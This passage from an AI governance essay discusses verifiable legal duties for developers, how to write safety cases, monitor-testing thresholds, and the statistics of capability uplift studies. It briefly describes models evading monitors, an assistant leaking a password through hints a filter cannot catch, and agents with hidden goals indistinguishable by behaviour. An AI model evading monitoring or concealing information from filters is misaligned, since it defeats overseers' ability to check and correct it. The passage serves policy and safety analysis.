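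Kaplan suggests also tracking the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the actual danger but harder to measure. For example, a test can show that a model evades a monitor, but not that it never could. The condition for lifting a limit also needs a definition. "We can monitor the model" is too vague, but a developer could test whether a monitor catches at least 95% of planted violations and raises false alarms on at most 1% of harmless actions.

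### Legal duties that developers can meet

A legal duty works best if someone can tell whether a developer has met it. The table shows how a legislator could reword some duties that fail this test.

| Duty | Problem | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The system must never reveal personal data | No verifier can decide this for every program | Filter every message for listed identifiers, and test for other leaks |
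| The system must treat all groups equally | Measures of fairness can conflict | Name the measure, and justify the choice |
| The developer must show that the model has no dangerous abilities | Tests cannot rule out every ability | Name the abilities, test methods and acceptable uncertainty |
| Models must be tested if their training takes more than 10^26 operations | Capable models may need less | Also require tests when a model reaches a stated capability score |

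The last row reflects recent experience. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) cites Anthropic's Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) had argued that progress from sources other than larger pretraining runs would complicate regulation.

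Courts can also judge a developer's conduct instead of the system. Großmann notes that negligence depends on what someone could have known at the time, not just on whether the outcome was bad. A developer could therefore meet a duty to carry out specified tests and respond to the results, even if nobody can prove the system safe. Legislators could also make developers pay for any harm, whether or not they were careful. That rule doesn't require anyone to verify a system in advance, but it offers little protection against a disaster too large for any company to compensate for.

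### What a safety case must show

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its author has to decide which claims need a proof and which need only a measurement. For example, if an assistant knows a password and a filter checks its messages, a proof about the filter can support the claim that no message contains the password. But the assistant might also reveal the password through hints, which the filter can't recognise. To support a claim about hints, the developer needs tests and a stated failure rate.

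Many developers' safety cases depend on showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes frameworks in which developers specify in advance which abilities would be intolerable without sufficient safeguards. In one test, novices simulate steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and evaluators compare the two groups' success rates.

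Suppose 5 of 50 novices succeed without the model and 10 of another 50 succeed with it. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 24. The test found no statistically significant effect, but it would be misleading to conclude that the model doesn't help. The safety case should state that the results are compatible with an increase of up to 24 points, and explain whether the safeguards would be sufficient in that case. Narrowing the interval to ±3 points would take about 1,070 people in each group.

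### Research that could change a verdict

The reason a guarantee is missing affects which research is worth funding. More tests can reduce statistical uncertainty, but they can't reveal which of two goals an agent has if both produce the same behaviour. Work on reading models' internal activity could help tell them apart. Faster proof search helps when a short proof exists. If a property is undecidable for the whole class of systems, researchers can look for a narrower class that is still useful. If two requirements conflict, someone has to decide which matters more.

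An important unknown for the perplexity proposal is how much reinforcement learning can improve a fixed pretrained model. If the gain were small and predictable, a limit on loss would also limit the capability of finished models. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that further training could already turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. In that case, a limit on loss alone would not restrict capability for long. Developers could investigate this by applying their newest reinforcement learning methods to pretrained models from several earlier years and measuring how much each improves.
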